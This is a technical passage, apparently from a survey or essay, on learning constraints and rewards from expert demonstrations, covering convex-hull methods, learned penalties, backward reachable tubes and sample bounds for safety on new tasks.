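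Excluding (4, 0) looks odd, because this policy involves as much speeding as (4, 1) and less time too close to other cars. In effect, the lower edge of the triangle requires anyone who speeds to spend at least a quarter as long following too closely. The hull is provably the largest set that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone. A designer who knows that both features are harmful could add this knowledge, and (4, 0) would then be guaranteed safe too.

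### What the caution costs

Suppose the true rule is a limit of 4 on each feature, and a new task, such as an urgent delivery, gives one point for every second of either feature. The best safe policy is at (4, 4) and earns 8. The best policy in the hull earns 5, so the agent loses 3 points, which Lindner and colleagues call policy regret.

The regret provably shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, but this result needs stronger assumptions than the safety guarantee does. The experts must be optimal, or at least more likely to choose policies with higher reward. Rewards must be weighted sums of the same features as the costs, and new tasks must come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones.

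A reward of this kind always has a maximum at a corner of the true safe set. If an earlier expert has already been at the best corner for the new task, the agent loses nothing. If a corner is best for a fraction p of tasks, the chance that k demonstrations miss it and it is best for the next task is (1 − p)ᵏp. Summing this over all corners gives an upper bound on the chance of any loss. With four equally likely corners, 11 demonstrations bring that bound below 5%. If nobody knows how likely each corner is, the general bound requires 349 demonstrations. The number of corners can also grow rapidly with the number of features.

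A corner with p = 0 never appears, however many demonstrations there are. If no demonstrated task rewarded both speeding and close following, the hull may never include (4, 4), and the agent will keep losing points on urgent deliveries. The safety guarantee holds wherever the new reward comes from, so CoCoRL keeps the agent from breaching the constraints even on an unfamiliar task, but it guarantees good performance only on familiar ones.

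On task C, the result depends on the features chosen. If they include the occupancy of every patch of ground, the agent can only mix the routes that experts took on A and B. If none of those routes passes the goal of C, the agent never reaches it. When the dynamics change as well, the hull may contain no policy that the agent can carry out. Even when it contains one, the optimiser may fail to find it. When this happened in the driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues, the car stopped before the intersection.

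Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the agent replay what experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues partly concede this. If the rewards are weighted sums of the features and the environment stays the same, CoCoRL does no better than an agent that stores the demonstrated policies and picks the best one. Mixing policies cannot help in that case, because a mixture earns a weighted average of their rewards, which is never higher than the best policy's reward.

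The objection is weaker when the features describe only part of the behaviour, because policies that no expert used can then have the same feature expectations as a mixture. For their driving experiments, Lindner and colleagues built the hull from four features: speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. They left out the direction of travel, so the hull allowed a car to drive straight on even when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns. If they had included a feature for going straight, its value would have been zero in every demonstration, and the hull would have forbidden going straight.

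Leaving a feature off the list permits any amount of it. This was sensible for the direction of travel, because the designers knew going straight was legal. If the drivers had also been avoiding a closed road ahead, the same omission would have let the car drive onto it. CoCoRL's guarantee therefore requires the list to include every feature the real prohibitions depend on, which someone has to judge before seeing the new task.

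### Estimating the answer from similar examples

When there are too many states to list, most methods train a neural network to assign a cost to each state. Training fits these costs to the examples. In states the examples don't cover, the cost depends on which examples the network treats as similar, and usually nobody chooses this explicitly.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, make part of the choice explicit by using a distance threshold. Their algorithm collects runs that earn at least as much reward as the expert's. It treats states on those runs as forbidden if they are farther than the threshold from the nearest demonstrated states, and trains a network to distinguish them from the demonstrated ones. With a threshold of zero, it counts nearly every state the expert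 did not visit as forbidden, while a large threshold leaves most of them permitted.

Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, and they think a parameter like this is generally unavoidable. For a simulated cheetah robot with an 18-dimensional state, they set it by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are forbidden. In a task where a robot arm had to reach around obstacles, one version of the method identified 94% of the forbidden points, but more than half of the points it marked as forbidden were safe.

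The expert's own run earns the most on task A, so the network receives no examples of forbidden states, and its output for X depends only on how it happens to extrapolate.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A network that is accurate on average can still be dangerous, because the agent looks for the highest-reward route that the network permits rather than choosing states at random. If the network wrongly permits a forbidden route with a high reward, the agent will probably take it, though the same mistake has no effect if the route's reward is low.

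Even if a network's accuracy stays the same, a breach becomes more likely when a new task has more forbidden routes that beat the best legal one. Suppose the network permits 1% of forbidden routes. If a task has only one forbidden route that beats the best legal one, the chance of a breach is 1%. If it has 100 such routes and the errors are independent, the chance is 63%. Similar routes tend to share errors, which lowers this figure.

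Training widens the difference between familiar and new tasks. The usual training loop repairs only the gaps that the agent reaches while pursuing the training rewards. A new reward leads the agent to other gaps, and there is no expert on the new task to compare the agent with.

Papadopoulos and Vouros analyse a common model in which the network gives each step a probability φ of being safe. The weight of a route is exp(R) multiplied by the φ of every step, so a high reward can outweigh a φ of about 0.5 on some steps. If φ is 0.5 for entering X and 1 everywhere else, and the agent chooses between the two routes in proportion to their weights, it crosses X in 6% of runs on A, 58% on B and 99% on C. To keep the figure on C to 1%, φ for entering X would have to be below 0.0001, and that is a lot of confidence to expect that X is unsafe when no demonstration goes there.

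When the agent is also uncertain about the rest of the ground, a penalty intended to keep it away from unfamiliar states can push it towards the forbidden shortcut. If φ is 0.5 for every step on C, the 8-step detour is penalised by a factor of 256, while the 3-step route through X is penalised by a factor of only 8.

The maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues show signs of this selection effect. A planner looked for short paths through the cells that a learned map marked as safe, and a controller followed them. Zhang and colleagues tested maps from their own method and from earlier ones, including ICSDICE, and ran the same planner on the true map for comparison. Each entry in the table below gives the average total reward, followed by the share of time steps that broke the true constraint.

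| Maze | True map | ICSDICE map | Zhang and colleagues' map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2; 1.8% | −45.8; 17.4% | −55.6; 4.2% |
| Wide | −70.2; 3.2% | −63.4; 20.0% | −68.5; 8.5% |
| Disk | −48.5; 0.0% | −47.1; 14.0% | −48.3; 8.0% |
| Zigzag | −68.3; 6.0% | −56.4; 20.9% | −62.4; 9.3% |

In every maze, the planner with a learned map earned more on average than the planner with the true map, and broke the constraint more often. This would be expected if the planner were finding shortcuts through forbidden cells that the learned map marked as safe. The evidence is not conclusive, because the controller clips corners even with the true map, and in three of the mazes the extra reward from Zhang and colleagues' own map is smaller than the variation between training runs.

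Learned constraints can also be too loose or too strict. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested several methods on four simulated tasks, giving each method 40 human demonstrations per task, none of which broke a constraint. One method, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over constraints. On a task of navigating between obstacles, its average cost was 63, compared with 57 for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no constraint. On a task with only boundaries, it reduced the cost from 409 to 5. On a third, button-pressing task, it reduced the cost from 432 to 35, but the reward fell from 12 to −14 and the agent no longer did the task.

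Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, is designed to remove the attraction of unfamiliar states by discouraging the agent from valuing an unfamiliar action more highly than a demonstrated action with which the algorithm matches it. On the obstacle task, this reduced the cost by 30% compared with the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, but also reduced the reward by about 80%. Limiting the value of unfamiliar behaviour moves a learner towards forbidding it, with a similar loss of performance.

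### Choosing a default

An agent that is too cautious on task C loses at most the 7 points that the task offers. The reward does not include the harm from crossing X, which could range from trivial to fatal. Forbidding by default is therefore better when a breach would be serious or irreversible, as long as the agent has something safe to do when it finds no permitted plan. For example, a car can usually stop safely before an intersection, but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

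Permitting by default makes sense when there is independent evidence that most things are allowed. In their experiment with the volunteers, for example, Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people crossing the empty floor, so they knew that the whole floor had been free, and the algorithm only had to find what had changed. Permitting by default is also reasonable when breaches do little harm and are easy to reverse, or when experts have already demonstrated tasks with the same incentives to break the rules as the new task.

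Estimating from similar examples works best when the danger changes gradually with something the network can measure, such as the distance to an obstacle. It is a poor way to learn a property boundary across a lawn, where the grass looks the same on both sides. It is also risky when the new task offers much larger rewards for unfamiliar behaviour than the training tasks did, because a small error in the estimate is then enough to cause a breach.

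The defaults also differ in how people discover and correct mistakes. An overcautious agent fails visibly, and its owner can correct it with another demonstration. In the driving example, a safe demonstration at (4, 4) would add that point to the hull without weakening the guarantee for any other policy. With a permissive learner, people may not discover a missing prohibition until the agent violates it. A network can err either way, and retraining it on a new example may also change its output for unrelated states.

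## When the learner acquires something other than the prohibition

An agent can fail on a new task even if the prohibition was binding in training. On task B, several things would keep an agent out of X, including a modest penalty for entering it, and the learner may learn one that works only under the training rewards or dynamics. The agent then behaves like the expert until those rewards or dynamics change.

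### A penalty that is too small

On task B, going through X would earn 1 more than going around it, so any penalty above 1 for entering X explains the expert's detour. The table shows the route an agent takes under different penalties, followed by what it would earn for going around X and for going through it.

| Penalty for entering X | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | around (6 or 3.5) | through (4 or 4.5) | through (2 or 6.5) |
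| 2 | around (6 or 2) | around (4 or 3) | through (2 or 5) |
| 6 | around (6 or −2) | around (4 or −1) | around (2 or 1) |

With a penalty of 2, the agent matches the expert on A and B but crosses X on C. The demonstrations set a minimum for the penalty, equal to the most points that crossing X would gain on any training task, but they don't show how much higher it should be. More demonstrations of B would leave the minimum at 1. A demonstration of C would raise it to 5, which is still too low for a task where crossing X gains 8 points.

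Training raises the penalty only while the agent still behaves differently from the expert, so the penalty tends to end up fairly close to the minimum. In Scobee and Sastry's model, a penalty of 5.6 reduces crossings on B to 1% of runs, which is hard to distinguish from an expert who never crosses. With the same penalty, the agent crosses in 35% of runs on C.

A designer could enforce a hard constraint by multiplying the learned penalty by a million after training, if the penalty were exactly zero on all legal ground. But a neural network usually assigns small penalties to legal ground too, so a penalty of 0.001 for an ordinary step would become 1,000. The multiplied penalty would also be wrong for a soft constraint, which allows a limited amount of the penalised behaviour.

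### Why one penalty may not fit two tasks

Lindner and colleagues prove two results about replacing constraints with inferred rewards. Both proofs use a world with one state and two actions, which we can picture as a delivery robot choosing between two bridges. Each bridge may carry at most half of the deliveries on average, so the only permitted policy is to toss a coin before each delivery.

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that infers a reward from this robot's behavior without accounting for the limits has to give both bridges the same reward, because otherwise tossing a coin would not be optimal. But if the rewards are equal, always taking the first bridge is also optimal, and that policy breaks the limit. The example works because an unconstrained decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may not.

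This result matters less for algorithms that add a bonus for randomness, as many popular ones do. When rewards are equal, the bonus makes tossing a coin the only optimal policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a constrained problem with such a bonus has the same solution as an unconstrained problem in which the agent receives the right penalty for each unit of cost. However, the right penalty differs from task to task.

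Lindner and colleagues' other result concerns two tasks with known rewards. On the first task, both bridges earn 1. On the second, the second bridge earns 1 and the first earns nothing. The expert tosses a coin on both tasks, since nothing else is allowed. To explain this with a penalty, the learner has to make the two bridges equally attractive. No single penalty does this on both tasks, because the first task requires equal penalties and the second task requires a penalty that is larger by 1 for the second bridge.

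The same thing would happen on the patches of ground if the rule allowed one crossing of X in every ten runs. An expert who uses up this allowance crosses X in some runs and goes around it in others, so the penalty must make both routes equally attractive to her. That penalty is exactly 1 on task B and exactly 5 on task C. Under a hard constraint, the penalty only has to be large enough, so a penalty of 6 explains all three tasks.

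Kim and colleagues' method avoids the contradiction because its inner loop is constrained reinforcement learning. The tasks share one cost function, and the algorithm finds a separate multiplier for each task. Entering X can then have a cost of 1 on every task, with a multiplier of 1 on B and 5 on C. In the bridge example, the learner can assign a cost of 1 to the second bridge and use a multiplier of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second task.

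But rescaling does not add a prohibition that the learner never found. Suppose a third task rewards only the first bridge. The penalty on the second bridge does not discourage the robot from using the first, so it sends every delivery over the first bridge and breaks that bridge's limit. The learner missed this limit because it was slack on both training tasks. Removing it would not have let the expert earn more reward on either.

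### The case for learning a penalty

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the constrained inner loop in inverse constraint learning methods is unnecessary. These methods usually search for a cost function c and a multiplier λ, then train a policy on r − λc. If the learner can choose any positive multiple of any available cost function, then λc is also available, so a separate search for λ adds nothing. They prove that the problem without this search has the same optimal value. Training then needs two nested loops instead of three, and researchers can use methods from the much larger field of inverse reinforcement learning.

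Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. Their simplest version broke the constraint in fewer episodes than a standard three-level method, and a refined version also earned more reward before the first violation. The robots did the same tasks in testing as in training, so the results are evidence that penalties are easier to learn, but don't show how well they transfer.

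Hugessen and colleagues argue that an agent can still use a learned penalty as a constraint on a new task, because the penalty is the same as the original constraint up to a constant factor. The agent only has to find a new multiplier. For example, an agent that learned a penalty of 2 on task B could use it as a constraint on task C with a ceiling of zero. Training would raise the multiplier to 2.5, bringing the total penalty to 5, and crossing X would no longer be worthwhile. If this is right, the failure on C comes from keeping the penalty fixed and has little to do with how the agent learned it.

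I think this argument is correct for a well-learned penalty, but it depends on two conditions.

The learned cost has to be close to zero on legal ground, or the designer has to choose a ceiling that allows for the errors. If a network assigns a cost of 0.05 to every step of the 8-step detour on C, the detour's total cost is 0.4, and a ceiling of zero forbids it. A ceiling of 0.5 would permit the detour and still forbid X, but the designer has no demonstrations of C to help choose it.

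The learned function must also penalize X, not reward something else. A bonus of 2 for a patch on the expert's detour explains task B just as well as a penalty of 2 on X. If neither route on C touches that patch, the agent crosses X, and no multiplier can prevent it. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this risk by pushing the learned cost towards positive values, so that it can only discourage the agent from entering an area.

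### Fixed corrections compared with explicit constraints

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. The paper calls the penalty approach "inverse reward correction" because the learner adds a correction to the known reward until the expert's behaviour is optimal.

Reward correction needs less data, at least in theory. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger for explicit constraints by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. To learn an explicit constraint, the algorithm has to estimate whether each action the expert avoided would have earned more reward than the expert did. The bound also grows as the smallest difference in reward shrinks, so a constraint that barely binds takes more data to learn. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that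 the gap exists in practice, but reward correction did converge faster in Yue and colleagues' training gridworlds.

The disadvantage appears when the rewards change. In one of their examples, an unsafe route earns 2 and a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.1 to the unsafe route explains this choice, since it lowers that route's value to 0.9. If a new environment raises the unsafe reward to 2.1 and lowers the safe one to 0.9, the unsafe route is worth 1.0 after the correction, so the agent takes it. A change of 0.1 in each reward is enough because the correction left the safe route only 0.1 ahead in training.

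For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues prove that an explicit cost function can keep the agent away from every state-action pair that offers a reward advantage and breaks the constraint in both the old and the new environment. This covers a move from task B to task C, because entering X offers a reward advantage on both. It does not cover a move from A to C, because the constraint is slack on A. The guarantee does not hold under soft constraints, because the agent may visit any state as long as its total cost stays below the limit. Yue and colleagues still expect explicit costs to transfer better there, because changes in the reward do not offset them.

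When Yue and colleagues moved the learned functions to four gridworlds with larger rewards and more random movement, the fixed corrections led to violations and the explicit constraints did not. This does not contradict Hugessen and colleagues, who propose finding a new multiplier for each task, because the corrections Yue and colleagues tested stayed the same size.

### Rewards that absorb the constraint

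A related problem arises when the learner knows the constraint and has to infer the reward. Suppose a driver may use a shortcut on at most 75% of her trips, and she values it 2 points more than the main road. With a bonus for randomness, she would use it on 88% of her trips if there were no limit, so she uses it on 75%. A learner that ignores the limit infers that she values the shortcut only 1.1 points more. If the limit is removed, she increases her use to 88%, but an agent with the inferred reward stays at 75% because that reward partly reflects the constraint.

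This example comes from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also proves a broader negative result. If the learner may choose any reward function that explains the expert, the possible choices do not all lead to the same behaviour when the constraint thresholds change freely and the dynamics change even slightly. They would do so only if they all differed from the expert's reward by a constant.

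Potential shaping is one reason a learner can acquire something other than the prohibition. A learned reward might subtract 3 for every step onto a certain patch and add 3 for the step off it. Without discounting, these cancel on any route that crosses the patch, so demonstrations can't reveal them. If a new wall diverts a step that used to land on that patch to a different one, the reward still subtracts 3 for that step, but the agent no longer gets the 3 back by stepping off the original patch. The agent then avoids a step that the expert doesn't object to.

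Restricting the rewards the learner may choose can solve the problem, provided that no reward in the permitted class, apart from zero, is a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. The learner then cannot express the constraint as part of the reward, and it recovers the expert's reward exactly. Checking this condition requires knowing the dynamics and the constraints, so the result is of limited use to someone still trying to discover the constraints.

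A test in a 36-cell grid shows the size of the effect. The learner had the expert's exact occupancy measure, so sampling error did not affect the results. The table shows how far the learned behaviour fell short of the expert's best total, which includes the bonus for randomness. The restricted class allows rewards only in the 20 cells along the edge.

| Method | Same constraints as in training | Constraints removed |
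|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints, restricted rewards | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Knows the constraints, any reward per cell | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints, restricted rewards | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints, any reward per cell | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Among the methods that ignored the constraints, the more flexible one did better in training but worse once the constraints were gone. It could reproduce the effect of the constraints by adjusting the rewards of individual cells, and those adjustments were then wrong.

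The errors in this test reduced the agent's reward, and with the constraints removed, the agent had none to breach. Keeping the task reward and the shared constraint separate limits the damage from errors in other settings too. If the agent enforces a correct constraint separately, an error in the reward can make it do the task badly but cannot make the forbidden route permissible, as it could if the agent combined both in one number.

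### Learning where failure becomes unavoidable

The learner can also find an explicit constraint that is too large, because it depends on what the expert's vehicle could do. A car heading for a tree reaches a point before the crash where neither braking nor steering can prevent it. In control theory, the failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, and the backward reachable tube also includes the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

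Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish an expert who avoids only the failure set from one who avoids the whole backward reachable tube, when both have the same vehicle and reward.

1. The tube contains the failure set, so any policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set.
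2. A policy that enters the tube will eventually reach the failure set, whatever it does next. Any policy that always stays out of the failure set must therefore stay out of the tube.
3. The two experts can choose from exactly the same policies. Since they also have the same reward, the same policies are best for both.

Their demonstrations are therefore identical, and a learner cannot tell which rule they had in mind. Disturbances such as wind complicate step 2. Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst possible disturbance, so on a calm day a car might pass through it without crashing. The proof then holds only if the expert insists on being safe in the worst wind.

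A learner that forbids every state the expert never visits will forbid the tube. Qadri and colleagues prove this for a single round of an idealised algorithm. An unconstrained policy with some randomness visits every state, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. A perfect classifier that compares the two therefore assigns infinite cost to exactly the states in the tube. The proof requires the expert to visit every state outside the tube, which Qadri and colleagues consider difficult to guarantee in practice, although demonstrations of many tasks help.

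Qadri and colleagues tested the idea with two simulated cars and a round obstacle with a radius of 1. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the non-agile car by up to 0.7. Simulated experts, given the obstacle's location, provided about 200 demonstrations for each car, with many starts and goals. Qadri and colleagues then ran Kim and colleagues' algorithm on each car's demonstrations and compared the learned constraints with tubes they had computed from the equations of motion.

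The tube and the learned constraint were both only slightly larger than the obstacle for the agile car, and clearly larger for the non-agile car. The learned constraint matched the tube approximately, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places that the demonstrations did not cover. They also suggest that people had often taken the learned constraint to be the failure set because earlier experiments mostly used agile systems, where the difference is small.

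### Which way the error goes

Suppose a car and a truck are travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 10 metres to stop. The truck brakes half as hard and needs 20 metres. A constraint learned from good truck drivers forbids being closer than 20 metres to the wall at that speed. If the car follows this constraint, it starts to brake 10 metres earlier than necessary, so it loses some time but doesn't hit the wall.

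Qadri and colleagues derive the same direction of error in general, though they do not test it in simulation. With ideal coverage, the learned constraint contains the true failure set, so a policy that satisfies it is safe on any vehicle. Moving to a more agile vehicle makes the agent too cautious. If the constraint comes from a vehicle so agile that its tube equals the failure set, moving to a less agile vehicle adds no unnecessary caution, because the planner computes that vehicle's larger tube. Moving from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one can still make the agent somewhat too cautious. In some cases, no policy satisfies the learned constraint.

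These conclusions assume that the agent plans ahead. Suppose the truck inherits the car's constraint and checks only whether its current state is allowed. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, the state passes the check because the car could still stop, although the truck can't. A planner that looked far enough ahead would have found that every continuation from there enters the forbidden region, and would have braked earlier.

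The guarantee also fails when the demonstrations have incomplete coverage. The learned constraint may then miss part of the failure set, and a change of vehicle may lead the agent into that part. The excess caution that Qadri and colleagues predict therefore depends on demonstrations with good coverage, and it gives no assurance about a prohibition that was not binding in training.

One proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations from several vehicles, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. For the car and the truck, this gives the car's limit of 10 metres, and adding more agile vehicles would bring the limit closer to the wall. But if any one constraint misses a forbidden state, the combination misses it too. If each of three constraints independently misses a forbidden state with a probability of 10%, the combination misses it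 with a probability of 27%. The method therefore helps when the learned constraints are too strict, but makes the problem worse when they are too loose.

Another option is to describe the constraint with features that mean the same thing for every vehicle, such as contact with a tree. A rule against contact does not depend on braking distance. But someone has to choose the features, and the new vehicle's planner has to compute when contact becomes unavoidable.

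### Choosing which dynamics to demonstrate

Demonstrations under different dynamics also help learners recover rewards. Under a single set of dynamics, demonstrations don't reveal certain changes to the reward, such as the charge and refund that cancelled on the patch. With two sets, the only changes that remain undetectable are those that are undetectable under both. Earlier work showed that two experts with the same reward and suitably different dynamics are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the learner knows their policies exactly.

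*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that this is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of recordings. In the paper's counterexample, the experts prefer one of two states, but their actions barely affect which state comes next, so they behave almost the same whichever state they prefer. A learner can therefore infer the exact opposite of their reward and still explain the recordings almost perfectly. It then does very badly in a new environment where actions matter.

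Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how much two experts' dynamics differ, using the angle θ between the reward changes that leave each expert's behavior unchanged. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss under any new dynamics is at most proportional to ε / sin²(θ/2). For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound. The constants are large, so the bound is mainly useful for showing which factors matter. In a gridworld where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics similar to that expert's, which qualifies the earlier negative result about exact transfer.

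Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the dynamics. This makes sense when changing the environment is cheap and experts are expensive, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the expert for demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, until there is a rough estimate of the reward.
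2. For each set of dynamics, calculate how strongly the best policy depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
3. Ask for the next demonstration where this dependence is strongest.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

After the initial phase, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This rate does not depend on how many sets of dynamics are available. If other dynamics depend on a part of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveals, an additional error can remain under them, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

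In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped step 1 did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. When such a maze was open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that she valued all the reachable cells equally.

Villin and colleagues also tested learned rewards on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, after 100 demonstrations from ten training sets. When some training sets differed more than others, the worst loss was 0.13 if the learner actively chose among them, 0.20 if it took them in turn and 0.24 if it used only one. When they all differed from each other to a similar degree, most of the benefit came from using more than one. The worst loss fell from 0.18 with one set to 0.032 with sets taken in turn, and active choice barely improved on that, at 0.029.

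The method learns rewards rather than constraints, and the experiments used small worlds where the best policies could be computed exactly, but a similar approach could probably expose slack prohibitions. Suppose an obstacle on task A lengthens the way around X from 4 steps to 8. Going around now earns 2 and going through still earns 4, so an expert who goes around reveals a prohibition that no recording of the original task could have shown. If the obstacle blocked the detour completely, an expert who stayed where she was would also reveal the prohibition, because she would be giving up all 4 points. To find such obstacles, the learner could search for changes to the task that would make its own policy enter ground the experts have never crossed, and then ask an expert to demonstrate the changed task.

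## How much coverage buys how much safety on a new task

Demonstrations take experts' time, so a designer needs to know how many training tasks are enough. That depends on how the new task relates to the training tasks. If the demonstrations determine the whole constraint, the agent can obey it under any reward. If the new task merely comes from the same source as the training tasks, the agent can be safe on average, or on most tasks. If nothing connects the new task to the training tasks, no number of demonstrations is enough. Proofs are scarce in all of these cases. Zhang and colleagues note that inverse constraint learning has few theoretical guarantees of how accurately it recovers a constraint.

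### Determining the whole constraint

Expected cost is a sum of occupancies times costs, so each expert whose expected cost is exactly at the limit gives the learner one linear equation for the unknown costs. With enough different experts, the learner can solve for all the costs.

Suppose a world has one state and three actions with unknown costs c₁, c₂ and c₃, and the limit on the expected cost is zero. One expert at the limit takes the three actions 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Another takes them 40%, 10% and 50% of the time. This gives

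0.2c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.5c₃ = 0 and 0.4c₁ + 0.1c₂ + 0.5c₃ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c₁ = c₂, and then c₃ = −c₁. Up to a common factor, the costs are 1, 1 and −1, so the limit lies where the agent spends half its time on the first two actions combined. An expert who stays away from the limit shows which side of it is allowed.

Kim and colleagues state this idea as a lemma. It requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, so a world with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400. The constraint must keep each expert from earning a higher reward, and no expert's occupancies may be a mixture of the others'. Fewer experts can be enough in a discounted problem, because the dynamics already give one equation per state. In this example, 300 experts with independent equations would determine the cost of every policy. This is also why two experts were enough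 for three actions.

Tasks on which the constraint is slack do not count towards the total. If the constraint binds on 1% of tasks, collecting 400 useful experts takes about 40,000 tasks on average. The experts must also be optimal, and the learner must know their occupancies exactly.

The lemma does not cover a hard ban such as the one on patch X. It assumes that each expert's occupancy lies in the interior of the set of possible occupancies, so she takes every available action at least some of the time. An expert who obeys a hard ban never enters X, so the cost of X drops out of her equation. The lemma suits limits on averages, such as average speed, where slow stretches can make up for fast ones. To learn a hard ban, the learner needs the other kind of evidence, which is routes that would have earned more than the expert's.

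Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal. A learner only needs to know the costs in places where future rewards will lead it.

### Average safety on similar tasks

Kim and colleagues therefore assume that training tasks and new tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their multi-task method first discards every candidate constraint that any of the K training-task experts would break. It then runs the single-task loop on all K tasks at once, with one shared candidate constraint and a separate multiplier for each task. In each round it compares the policies with the experts on all tasks together. After the last round it keeps the candidate that does best on held-out demonstrations.

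Pooling demonstrations from several tasks makes the learned constraint less strict, because an expert on one task often visits states that experts on the other tasks had no reason to visit. Any candidate constraint that forbids those states contradicts her demonstration.

For episodes of T steps, the guarantee holds with high probability for at least one candidate from the loop. Averaged over tasks, the policies it leads to exceed the experts' violation by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T and fall short of the experts' reward by at most 2εT. Here ε̄ is the error from stopping the loop after a finite number of rounds, and ε is the error from seeing a finite number of tasks.

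The proof is easiest to follow for a hard constraint, with costs between 0 and 1:

1. In every round, the policies and the experts both obey the current candidate, so it assigns no cost to either.
2. The true constraint would have assigned the policies a cost equal to their real violations.
3. The rule for choosing candidates ensures that, averaged over the rounds, they score at most ε̄ per step less than the best fixed candidate would have. The true constraint cannot score higher than that best candidate.
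4. The average real violation is therefore at most ε̄T, and at least one round is no worse than the average.

Seeing only K tasks adds at most εT for errors in the scores and another 2εT for new tasks on which the learned constraint would forbid what the expert does. Kim and colleagues also allow negative costs, but then an expert can be further below the limit than the policy is, so step 1 no longer follows.

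The number of tasks is easy to miscalculate, because ε has two meanings in the paper. In the lemma that sets K, it is an error in the total for a whole episode, and K grows with (2T)²/ε². In the appendix, the proof of the theorem uses ε as an error per step. Converting the lemma to errors per step cancels the T² and leaves

K ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε²,

where M is the number of candidate constraints and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. For episodes of 100 steps, confusing the two meanings changes the answer by a factor of 10,000.

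The table uses 1,000 candidates, 100 steps per task and a 95% probability that the guarantee holds. A forbidden step has a cost of 1, rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, and the loop has run long enough to make ε̄ negligible.

| Error per step | Training tasks needed | Bound on average forbidden steps | Bound on average reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,120 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 23,500 | 9 | 6 |
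| 0.01 | 212,000 | 3 | 2 |

The number of candidates matters much less than the error. Increasing the candidates from a thousand to a million would raise the 212,000 tasks to about 350,000. The calculation leaves out the error from having only a few recordings of each task, which Kim and colleagues also ignore.

A bigger weakness is that the guarantee only limits the average. Suppose a prohibition binds on 1% of tasks, and the agent breaks it at all 100 steps of each of them. The average is one forbidden step per task, well within the bound of 3 that took 212,000 tasks to establish. By Markov's inequality, an average of 3 allows up to 6% of tasks to have 50 or more forbidden steps. The average is a poor summary of the risk if each of those steps injures someone.

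The theorem also shows only that at least one of the candidates the loop produced is good. Held-out demonstrations help find a good one, but if a prohibition was slack on all of them too, a candidate that omits it looks just as good as the true constraint. Lindner and colleagues make the same assumption about new tasks to show that CoCoRL's lost reward shrinks to zero.

### Bounding the share of tasks that go wrong

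For severe breaches, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks the rule is a more useful measure than the average violation. A standard argument from learning theory bounds this share, under stronger assumptions than Kim and colleagues make. It assumes that the experts are optimal, that the true constraint is among the candidates, and that the learner can compute the best reward under each candidate exactly. The learner then keeps only the candidates whose best reward equals the expert's on every training task.

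A candidate that gets the best reward wrong on more than 1% of tasks has less than a 0.99⁹⁸⁶ chance, or about 1 in 20,000, of surviving 986 independent training tasks. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any such candidate survives is at most 5%. So 986 tasks are enough for 95% confidence that a surviving candidate is wrong on at most 1% of new tasks. On the other 99%, the agent earns what the expert would have earned, and it has no incentive to break the constraint unless a forbidden route ties with the best legal one.

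This is far fewer than the 212,000 tasks in the table, partly because it relies on exact comparisons with perfect experts. A single habit or mistake by an expert could eliminate the true constraint.

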